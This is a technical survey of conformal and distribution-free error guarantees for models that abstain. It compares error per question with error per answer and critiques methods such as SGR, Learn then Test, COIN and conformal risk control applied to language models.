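# Conformal and distribution-free error guarantees for models that can abstain

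## What can be guaranteed about a model that abstains

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model decline some inputs so that its error rate on the rest is lower. For example, a classifier of medical images can diagnose the clear cases and leave the others to a doctor, and a language model can reply "I don't know". The idea goes back at least to 1957, when C.-K. Chow studied rejection rules for machines that read printed characters, and researchers still call it the "reject option". Several methods now let the user set a provable limit on errors in advance.

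Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe an abstaining model as an ordinary predictor f paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 on inputs that the model answers and 0 on inputs that it declines. In practice, g nearly always compares a confidence score for each prediction with a threshold, and the model answers when the score reaches the threshold. For an image classifier, the usual score is the largest of its output probabilities. The score need not be a true probability. It is meant to rank predictions from doubtful to safe, and if it ranks them badly, the guarantees still hold but the answer rate (the share of inputs that the model answers) drops. Geifman and El-Yaniv call this share "coverage", which has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

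To choose the threshold, the user needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Errors on these examples help predict errors on future inputs only if the examples resemble those inputs. The usual assumption is that the calibration and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are too, even though each draw changes which names are left. Temperatures on successive days are not exchangeable, because neighbouring days have similar temperatures and the seasons change.

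*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains two terms that recur in this field. A guarantee is distribution-free if it places no conditions, such as smoothness or a bell curve, on the distribution that produces the data. It is finite-sample if it holds for a calibration set of the size the user has, not only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Conformal guarantees also require nothing of the model, so they hold even if it fits the data very poorly.

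### Two error rates

There are two totals against which to count a wrong answer, and the choice between them matters more than any other in this subject.

Error per question = P(the model answers and is wrong)

Error per answer = P(the answer is wrong, given that the model answered) = error per question ÷ answer rate

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's notation, error per question is E[ℓ(f(X), Y) g(X)], where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Dividing this by E[g(X)] gives error per answer, which they call selective risk. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) defines an equivalent quantity, the false discovery rate, for language models with an explicit "IDK" output. Under this definition, an answer can count as correct if its meaning matches the reference, even if the wording differs.

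Suppose two models each receive the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 40 |
| Error per question | 5% | 4% |
| Error per answer | 50% | 5% |

Both models keep the error per question within 5%, but about half of the answers Model A gives are wrong. Limiting the error per question makes sense when the total number of mistakes matters most, for example when a program fills in a database and people complete the blanks. Someone who acts on a single answer needs a limit on the error per answer.

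A stricter threshold only removes answers, so it can't raise the error per question, but it can raise the error per answer. If one of ten answers is wrong and that answer has the highest score, raising the threshold until only it remains takes the error per answer from 10% to 100%. This is why conformal risk control and related methods suit the error per question, while SGR and Learn then Test are used for the error per answer.

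### Prediction sets and the single-label rule

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, does not abstain at all. It returns a set of labels, large when the model is unsure and small when it is not. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for the most common version, split conformal prediction:

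1. For each of n calibration examples, compute one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high value means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort these n values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the error level that the user tolerates. With 99 examples and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value.
3. For a new input, put into the set every label for which one minus its probability is no larger than the cut-off.

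The proof uses ranks. Suppose we compute the same value for the new input and its true label, which nobody knows yet. If the data are exchangeable, this hundredth value is equally likely to land in any position among the hundred. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the lowest 90 positions, which is exactly when it does not exceed the cut-off and the true label is in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument holds however good or bad the model is. With very few examples the guarantee still holds but is useless. For n = 8 and α = 10%, the cut-off would have to be the ninth-smallest value, but there are only eight, so the set has to contain every label.

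The result is a bound on set coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label: it is at least 1 − α.

A model can use conformal prediction sets to abstain by answering only when the set holds one label. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls such a set often the most desirable outcome, since it is unambiguous. Under this rule, 95% set coverage does not guarantee that 95% of the answers are correct.

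Under this rule, an answer is wrong when the set holds a single label that isn't the true one. Every wrong answer is therefore a coverage failure, and these occur on at most a share α of all inputs, so the error per question is at most α. The same argument bounds the error per answer only by α divided by the answer rate. Suppose Model A's task has two possible labels, and the model returns both on 900 questions and a single label on 100. The 900 two-label sets always contain the true label, so even if 50 of the 100 single labels are wrong, coverage is 95%, while the error per answer is 5% ÷ 10% = 50%.

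Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn the bound into an exact formula for tasks with two labels. They use a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random, so that the probability of a coverage failure equals α exactly. An empty set always fails, a double set never does, and hence

error per answer = (α − P(empty set)) ÷ P(single label).

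Suppose there are two possible labels and α = 5%. If the model gives a single label on 40% of inputs and never gives an empty set, 12.5% of its single-label answers are wrong. If 2% of the sets are empty, the error rate falls to 7.5%, because the empty sets account for 2 of the 5 percentage points of error. The user can estimate how often single-label and empty sets occur by counting them on a batch of unlabelled inputs. With three or more labels, a set of two wrong labels is also an error, so the same calculation gives an upper bound on the error rate of single-label answers.

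How much this matters depends on how often single labels occur. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour predictor on a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, with 100 training examples. At most about 40% of the sets held a single label at any setting of α, so α divided by the answer rate was always at least roughly 2.5α. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* presents a method that lowers this ratio by making single labels more frequent, but the method still guarantees only set coverage.

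Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the same problem as one of selective inference. A guarantee that holds over all inputs can fail on a subset chosen by looking at the predictions. Their remedy is to compute the cut-off only from calibration examples that pass the same selection, which restores coverage on the selected inputs. However, the resulting prediction sets may contain several labels, so the remedy alone does not bound the error of single answers.

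Language models can also meet a target for errors per question while getting a large share of their answers wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated Ministral-8B on one collection of trivia questions and moved it to another, using a procedure that adjusts the threshold as feedback comes in to steer the error per question toward 10%. The model declined 91% of the new questions and got 34% of its answers wrong. Because it answered so few questions, this was only about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, well within the target.

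### Average and high-confidence guarantees

Set coverage of 95% is an average over both future inputs and the calibration sets the user might have drawn. If half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with 2% error and the other half to one with 8%, the average error is 5% and the guarantee at α = 5% holds. But the user draws one calibration set and keeps it, so there is a 50% chance that the deployed model has an 8% error rate.

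A high-confidence guarantee rules this case out by adding a second parameter δ, the allowed probability of failure. The error of the chosen threshold must stay at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, at most one calibration set in ten may lead to an error above 5%, compared with five in ten in the example.

Neither the average guarantee nor the high-confidence guarantee implies the other. An average error of 5% ensures only that at most one calibration set in ten gives an error of 50% or more. A high-confidence guarantee with α = 5% and δ = 10% keeps the error to at most 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets, but it doesn't limit the error for the rest, so the average error could be as high as 14.5%.

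In split conformal prediction, coverage varies rather little from one calibration set to another. If the data are independent draws and the scores have no ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution whose standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 calibration examples and α = 10%, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-confidence result requires the calibration scores to settle near their true distribution, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability does not ensure this.

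To guarantee a failure rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the method at the lower level α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of calibration examples. For α = 10%, δ = 10% and n = 500, this level is 5.2%, which makes the prediction sets larger and usually leaves fewer single labels. With 5,000 examples, the level is 8.5%. They also apply the correction to the single-label rule and put the reduced level in the numerator of their formula. This looks like a mistake, because the corrected procedure ensures, with confidence 1 − δ, a failure rate of at most α, not the reduced level, so the numerator should keep the original α.

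Both kinds of guarantee are still averages over inputs, so they can hold even when a model does badly on a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. Sets that always cover the larger group and never the smaller have 90% coverage. Similarly, an abstaining model that makes no errors on 90% of its answers and is wrong on half of the rest has an error rate of 5% per answer.

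### The least a model must decline

Some targets are out of reach without heavy abstention, whatever the method. Let μ be the share of inputs on which the model would err if it answered everything, and suppose that μ exceeds the limit α on the error per answer. Kotte derives the minimum in a few lines. Call the answer rate p. Errors among the answered inputs make up at most αp of all inputs. Errors among the declined inputs make up at most 1 − p, which is the case where every one of them would have been wrong. Together they must account for μ:

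μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and therefore 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If a model would get μ = 24% of its inputs wrong by answering all of them, and at most α = 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, it has to decline at least 15.6% of its inputs. On 1,000 questions, it would get 240 wrong. If it declines 156 of those 240, 84 of the remaining 844 answers are wrong, which is just under 10%.

The figure of 24% comes from Kotte's test of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The loss in this test gives partial credit, but the bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The 3-billion-parameter version had a loss of 42%, which raises the minimum to 35.6%. On the question set Natural Questions, five smaller models averaged 80% error, and the minimum was 78%. Users can estimate μ from labelled data, and this is worth doing before they choose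 a method.

The minimum assumes a perfect score, one that places every wrong answer below every right one. At the opposite extreme is a score that carries no information about correctness. Then the answers above any threshold are a random sample of all answers, and 24% of them are wrong no matter where the threshold lies. The only way to keep the error per answer below 10% is to answer nothing. Error per question behaves quite differently, since declining at random does reduce it. For μ = 24% and a limit of 10%, the shares of inputs that the model must decline are:

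| Limit of 10% on | Perfect score | Uninformative score |
|---|---|---|
| Error per answer | 15.6% | 100% |
| Error per question | 14% | 58.3% |

In the bottom right cell, the model answers a randomly chosen 41.7% of the questions and still gets 24% of those answers wrong. It meets its target, but its answers are no more reliable than before.

Real scores lie between the extremes, often nearer the bad one. Kotte measured how often a score ranks a good output above a bad one, where 50% is chance. On the news text, the figure was 54% for the probability that the model assigns to its own output and 71% for agreement among repeated samples. Agreement reached 82% on trivia questions. Even a somewhat informative score can fail completely at a strict target. Suppose the score only separates the inputs into a confident half with 14% errors and a doubtful half with 34%. The overall error is again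 24%, and the model still cannot answer anything under an error limit of 10% per answer.

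## High-confidence limits on the error per answer: SGR and Learn then Test

SGR and Learn then Test both bound the error per answer using the exact upper limit on a binomial proportion that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. They differ in how they search for a threshold, and most of the difficulty is in that search.

### One fixed threshold

Suppose the user picks a threshold before looking at the calibration labels, and the calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution that future inputs will follow. If k examples score above the threshold, each of these k answers is wrong with the same unknown probability, the error per answer. The number of errors among them, x, therefore follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value b that solves

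P(Binomial(k, b) ≤ x) = δ.

The bound b is the error rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is δ. If 2 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the bound at δ = 5% is 6.2%. The bound falls below the true error rate only when the calibration set contains unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ.

With no errors at all, the equation becomes (1 − b)^k = δ, and b is at most α when

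k ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

Zhou and Wang (2026) use this formula in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* to work out when a calibration set is too small to certify anything. For α = δ = 5%, the user needs 59 accepted answers with no errors. One error raises the number to 93, and two raise it to 124. Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound that many papers use because it has a simple formula, would require 600 error-free answers.

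The guarantee holds for a single threshold chosen in advance, but users want to try many and keep the loosest that passes. This makes them more likely to pick a threshold where the calibration set contains unusually few errors by chance, so the bound at that threshold can fail with probability greater than δ.

Choosing a threshold without a bound is worse. In simulations with 200 calibration examples, Zhou and Wang chose the loosest threshold whose error on those examples was at most 5%. The error on new data then exceeded 5% in 49–73% of trials, depending on how often the model was wrong overall. When they used the exact bound and divided δ among all 200 candidate thresholds, the error stayed within the limit in every trial, but the model answered less than 1% of inputs. With a 10% limit and a model that was wrong on 10% of inputs overall, the exact bound allowed answers to 54.5% of inputs,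 while Hoeffding's inequality allowed none.

### SGR

Selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), the algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017, reduces the cost by trying only a few thresholds. It takes m calibration examples and a target error, and proceeds by binary search:

1. Sort the examples by confidence score, from lowest to highest.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle example, and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
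3. Compute the binomial bound, with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the lowest score still in play, so that the model answers more. Otherwise move halfway towards the highest.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

With m = 5,000 there are 13 steps, so each bound may fail with probability at most δ/13. These 13 probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

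This would be correct if the 13 thresholds did not depend on the labels, but only the first is fixed in advance, at the middle score. The second depends on whether the first passed, and therefore on errors that the second bound counts again. There are two possible thresholds at the second step, four at the third, and nearly 5,000 over the whole search. A proof that covered all of them would have to divide δ by about 5,000 instead of 13.

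The smaller correction can be justified if the user fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and the true error per answer never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. In this case, a search that made no mistakes would follow a single route, passing every safe threshold and failing every unsafe one. A real search can leave this route by failing a safe threshold, but it then tries only stricter thresholds, which are also safe. The first unsafe threshold to pass must therefore be on this route, which has only 13 steps. But the error per answer can rise at stricter thresholds, and SGR takes its candidates from the calibration scores, so the published proof still has a gap. This gap doesn't show that SGR often exceeds its limit in practice.

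A second problem is that SGR returns the threshold from its last step even if that threshold missed the target. If m = 5,000, δ = 5% and no threshold passes, the thirteenth step accepts only the most confident calibration example. Even if the model got that example right, the bound is 99.6%. The theorem covers the bound that SGR returns, not the user's target. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledge in a footnote that the two can be far apart when the confidence score ranks inputs badly. Keeping the last threshold that passed, and declining everything if none did, fixes this problem.

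Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that SGR's binary search may not find a threshold that meets the target, because the error per answer can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. For example, if the middle threshold fails, SGR never tests looser ones, though one of them might have passed. The model may then answer fewer questions than it could, but this is dangerous only if the user doesn't check the returned bound against the target.

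In the original experiments, the algorithm returned bounds close to their targets. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to calibrate a network that was right on 93.5% of images. With a target of 1% and δ = 0.1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a network with a 2% target answered 21% of images. These networks are long outdated, but researchers still use the algorithm. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from mass spectra, restates the binary search and its guarantee unchanged.

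### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for a threshold as testing many hypotheses at once. The user chooses a grid of thresholds before seeing the calibration data. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the error per answer exceeds α, so rejecting it certifies the threshold. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the error rate were exactly α. For 59 accepted answers with no errors and α = 5%, the p-value is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. For a single threshold, this test is equivalent to checking the Clopper–Pearson bound, because the p-value is at most δ exactly when the bound is at most α.

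The simplest correction for testing many thresholds is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. The user may then choose any threshold that passes, even after comparing how many inputs the model answers at each one. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same examples, and their tests tend to fail together.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. It tests them in an order chosen in advance, normally from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed. To return a threshold whose true error exceeds α, the procedure must pass the first such threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. The order and the data distribution determine which threshold this is, so it doesn't depend on the calibration set.

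This argument doesn't require a monotone loss. If the error per answer goes up and down along the sequence, the procedure may stop early and decline questions it could have answered safely, but the limit still holds. Bonferroni's correction doesn't require one either.

A fixed sequence needs to start at a threshold that accepts enough examples. The strictest thresholds accept so few that they fail the test even when every accepted answer is correct, and one failure ends the search. The user can estimate a suitable starting threshold from a separate batch of unlabelled inputs. Alternatively, the search can start from several thresholds and divide δ among them.

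For α = δ = 5%, the procedures need the following numbers of accepted answers, if none of them is wrong:

| Procedure | Level of each test | Error-free answers |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, or one step of a fixed sequence | 0.05 | 59 |
| SGR with m = 5,000 | 0.05/13 | 109 |
| Fixed sequence with 20 starting points | 0.05/20 | 117 |
| Bonferroni over 1,000 thresholds | 0.05/1,000 | 194 |
| Bonferroni over 5,000 thresholds | 0.05/5,000 | 225 |

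The last row gives the number SGR would need if its proof accounted for every route. It is less than four times the number for a single threshold, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. The difference matters most when labels are scarce or the score is poor, because a long run of correct answers is then hard to find.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared methods on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants. With a limit of 10% on the error per question, fixed-sequence testing let the model answer 94.0% of requests, against 73.8% for Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for every threshold. A limit on the error per answer involves the same correction for multiple tests.

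In an early demonstration on ImageNet images, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images, α = 15%, δ = 10% and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. They dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. A threshold that accepts exactly 25 passes the test only if at most one of those 25 answers is wrong. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits but reported the answer rate only in a plot.

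### COIN: the binomial bound for language models

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the binomial bound to question answering. The language model gives one answer per question, with an uncertainty score. For multiple-choice questions the score is the entropy of the model's predictions, and for open questions it is semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. COIN computes the Clopper–Pearson bound at each threshold and selects the loosest threshold such that the bound is at most α at that threshold and all stricter ones.

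This is effectively fixed-sequence testing. It needs no Bonferroni correction, because a fixed sequence is valid whether or not the error per answer rises steadily as the threshold loosens. Wang and colleagues also conclude that no correction is needed, but they wrongly base this on the error typically rising. Taken literally, the rule certifies nothing, because the strictest thresholds accept too few answers to pass. Elsewhere they describe a simpler rule, which takes the loosest threshold whose own bound is within α. That rule needs a correction because it can skip over thresholds that fail.

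The tests covered five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA and the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Half the data was used for calibration, δ was 5%, and each result is an average over 100 random splits. With α = 15%, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct CommonsenseQA answers, while conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate predictor of correctness, kept 49%. With α = 19%, COIN kept every correct answer, apparently because the model was wrong on only about 16.5% of all questions and no longer had to abstain.

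At α = 15%, the average error was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. Both averages are within the limit, but a high-confidence guarantee concerns how often the error exceeds the limit, and Wang and colleagues report only the mean and standard deviation.

Another of their results suggests that the error exceeded the limit too often. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at α = 25%, the version of COIN with Hoeffding's inequality kept 92% of correct answers, 13 points more than the version with the exact bound. Hoeffding's bound is looser, which can only make the threshold stricter, so that version should never keep more. The gap arises because the scoring records zero for any split where the test error exceeds α. The exact version must therefore have exceeded α in at least about 13% of splits, while the guarantee allows only 5%. Some of the excess may be chance variation in the test data,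 since the guarantee concerns the true error and not the error on a finite test set.

### When the mix of inputs changes

All these limits assume that future inputs resemble the calibration set. Zhou and Wang tested this assumption on simulated data with six groups of unequal difficulty. When calibration and test data contained all six groups, the error rate under the exact bound with α = δ = 10% never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27% of trials.

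They traced the same failure in a detector of AI-generated images to particular image generators. With the error limit set at 20%, the detector misclassified almost none of the images it accepted from BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23–30% of those from Midjourney and VQDM. The limit held in every trial where the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and failed in every trial where the test set included all three.

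Their remedy is to compute a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this cut failures from 27% to 1% of trials, but the answer rate fell from 62% to 2%. The remedy also gives no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration set.

A change in the proportions of groups already in the calibration data can be enough to break the limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on school science questions. They calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, with a limit of 10% and δ = 5%, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Qwen3-4B's error over all answers exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 bootstrap trials, which resampled the calibration and test questions. The paper's introduction describes these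 as failures of the per-group limit, but its own definition refers to the error over all answers. The error in the worst group exceeded the limit in 70–96% of trials, depending on the model and setting.

Two details make the 47% less striking. The difficulty groups came from the same confidence score as the threshold, and the figure fell to 31% when another model's score defined the groups. The limit also failed in 11% of trials without any shift. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. A more likely cause is that they took the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search. They also counted failures on a test set of fewer than 600 questions, so chance alone can push the measured error over the limit.

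The repair gives each difficulty group its own threshold and divides δ among the groups. If every group keeps its error per answer within 10%, any mixture of the groups does too. If a question fails its group's threshold, the method tries a general threshold, calibrated on the questions that the groups left unanswered. In tests without a shift, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. The answer rate fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The proof still does not correct for the 100 thresholds within each group, so the formal guarantee is weaker than claimed.

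Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough to match the repaired system's answer rate, it protected the worst group about equally well. With Qwen, both systems exceeded the limit for that group in 1% of trials, with or without the shift. However, setting the single threshold this way required the repaired system's answer rate on the test questions, which a user with only one threshold would not know.

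## Limits on the error per question: conformal risk control and conformal abstention

The error per answer is hard to limit because a stricter threshold changes both the number of wrong answers and the number of answers. The error per question has a fixed denominator, the number of questions, which allows a simpler method with a short proof.

Let the loss on a question be 1 if the model answers it wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. A stricter threshold only removes answers, so it never increases the loss on any question. The loss on each question is therefore monotone in the threshold, and so is the average loss.

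### The theorem and its proof

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to limit the average of any bounded monotone loss. For a threshold λ, let W(λ) be the number of the n calibration questions that the model would answer wrongly. The user picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and declines everything if no threshold does. For a loss between 0 and B, W is the sum of the calibration losses, and B replaces the 1 in the numerator. If the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, the error per question is at most α, averaged over calibration sets and test questions.

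The proof compares this threshold with one that nobody can compute:

1. Suppose we knew the correct answer to the test question and could pool it with the calibration questions. Let λ* be the loosest threshold at which the model answers at most a share α of these n + 1 questions wrongly.
2. The user's rule adds 1 to the count of wrong answers, as if the test question were certain to be one of them. This is the worst case, so any threshold that passes the rule also keeps the pooled error within α. The user's threshold is therefore at least as strict as λ*.
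3. Because the loss is monotone, the test question's loss at the user's threshold is no higher than at λ*.
4. The pool determines λ*, regardless of which question is the test question. By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 questions is equally likely to be that one. The probability of a wrong answer at λ* is therefore the share of wrong answers in the pool, which is at most α.

Step 3 fails for losses that can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, such as those behind the error per answer.

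Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label. With 99 examples and α = 10%, the rule allows 9 misses, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest value, as before.

When many scores are tied, there may be no loosest passing threshold. Suppose the scores are whole numbers and the model answers when the score is at least λ. Every λ slightly above 9 may pass while 9 itself fails. Searching a finite list of thresholds avoids this problem.

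The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the error with a single calibration set can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it misses. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in a large minority of splits.

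### What 999 examples allow

With n = 999 and α = 5%, the rule requires (W + 1)/1,000 ≤ 5%, so the model may get up to 49 calibration questions wrong, or about 4.9% of them. As a safety margin, the rule adds one error to W, whatever the size of the calibration set.

A high-confidence guarantee needs a wider margin. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) computes an upper confidence bound on the error at each threshold. It then chooses the loosest threshold such that the bound is below α at that threshold and at every stricter one. The method was developed for prediction sets, but it works for any monotone error rate.

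As in fixed-sequence testing, and for the same reason, the search needs no correction for the number of thresholds. But the strictest thresholds, where the search starts, are easier to pass here because every calibration question counts at every threshold, including those the model declines. For α = δ = 5%, they pass with as few as 59 calibration questions.

The number of errors the rule then allows depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality requires the observed error rate to stay below α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For δ = 5% this is 5% − 3.87% = 1.13%, or 11 errors. The exact binomial bound allows 38, because a true error rate of 5% would produce 38 or fewer errors with probability 4.4%, but 39 or fewer with probability 6.1%, which is above δ. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact bound when the loss is 0 or 1.

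The next table shows the resulting error rates when draws are independent, scores have no ties, and the model would exceed the limit if it answered every question.

| Rule | Errors allowed in 999 | Average error per question | Calibration sets that lead to an error above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 5.0% | 48% |
| Exact binomial, δ = 5% | 38 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Hoeffding, δ = 5% | 11 | 1.2% | fewer than one in a billion |

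Under conformal risk control, nearly half of all calibration sets lead to an error above the limit, though rarely far above it. For 95% of calibration sets, the true error lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The exact bound cuts the share above the limit to less than 5%, but the model answers somewhat fewer questions. Hoeffding's inequality gives far more certainty than the user asked for and leaves many more questions unanswered. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions and its score carries no information, it can answer an average of 25% of all questions under conformal risk control, 19.5% under the exact bound and 6% under Hoeffding's inequality.

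### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to language models in 2024. They use the loss defined above, so their "hallucination risk" is an error per question. They also use the same threshold rule, and their main addition is the confidence score.

A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, and the probability of any one wording shrinks as the text gets longer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore measure how well the model's answers to the same question agree. In the full version of their "match count", the model generates k responses to a question and then rates the similarity of each pair, given the question, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two responses match if the rating exceeds a cut-off. The response with the most matches becomes the answer, and its number of matches is the score.

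The number of comparisons grows with the square of k, so the experiments used a version with fewer comparisons. The answer was the response at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The score was how many of ten further responses, sampled at temperature 0.9, matched this answer.

The "expected match count" needs only one comparison prompt, in which the user gives the model the answer and the ten alternatives and asks how many of the alternatives mean the same as the answer. The score is the average of the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 60% to "8" and 40% to "9", the score is 8.4. This allows much finer thresholds than whole numbers, but the user needs access to the model's token probabilities.

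To get a high-confidence guarantee, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues mainly use the method of Bates and colleagues, with several different bounds. They also show that the ordinary conformal threshold satisfies a weaker high-confidence limit. Their argument uses Hoeffding's inequality and gives a limit of 8.8% for n = 999 and α = δ = 5%. The exact binomial bound would give 6.2%.

They also propose splitting the calibration set into ln(1/δ) parts, rounded up, and using the strictest of the resulting thresholds. For δ = 5% there are three parts. The average error for each part is at most α, so by Markov's inequality each threshold has at most a 1/e chance of an error above eα, where e is about 2.72. The chance that all three errors exceed eα is at most 1/e³, or 5%, and the strictest threshold's error is no higher than the others'. However, this only limits the error to 2.72α. To guarantee an error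 of at most 5%, the user would have to set α to 1.8%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because the model would decline too often.

### Errors in the labels

The theorem limits the rate of answers labelled as wrong. For free text, the label usually comes from another similarity score, and an answer counts as correct if its similarity to a reference reaches a cut-off β. If a wrong answer reaches the cut-off, the calibration omits that error. Labelling a correct answer as wrong only makes the model abstain more.

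Every truly wrong answer is either labelled wrong or a false match, so

true error per question ≤ labelled error per question + rate of false matches.

Raising β never increases the number of false matches, so conformal risk control can choose β too. A person checks n responses, and F(β) is the number of false matches among them. The correct choice is the lowest β for which (F(β) + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the tolerated rate.

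Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues print a different rule. Its sum runs over all responses labelled as not matching the reference, whether or not a person agrees. That sum is zero when β is so low that everything counts as a match, so the rule as printed would pick the lowest possible β and label every answer correct. The formula also lacks a factor of 1/n. Both look like misprints, because the reported figures fit the correct rule. On one dataset they accepted 4 mistakes in 100 checked responses and stated an allowance of 5 percentage points, which is about (4 + 1)/101. On another they found no mistakes and stated 1 point, or about 1/101.

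With these allowances, a 10% limit on the labelled error becomes a limit of 15% or 11% on the true error. The allowance can be larger for the error per answer, because it is divided by the answer rate. If the model answers 40% of questions, an allowance of 5 points per question can become 12.5 points per answer.

### Results with Gemini Pro

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest. One dataset, Temporal Sequences, contains 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them during the day. The model often answered these with several sentences of reasoning. The researchers also drew 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where most answers are short. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing.

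For TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if it contained at least half the words of the reference. On Temporal Sequences, this measure was wrong on 13 of 100 checked responses, so Gemini Pro itself judged whether the answers matched.

The table gives the results of conformal risk control with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is the average error per question divided by the average answer rate.

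| Dataset and limit | Score | Declined | Error per question | Error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| | Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| | Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
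| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| | Match count | 14.0% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| | Log-probability | 37.1% | 14.3% | 22.7% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| | Match count | 100% | 0% | none given |
| | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

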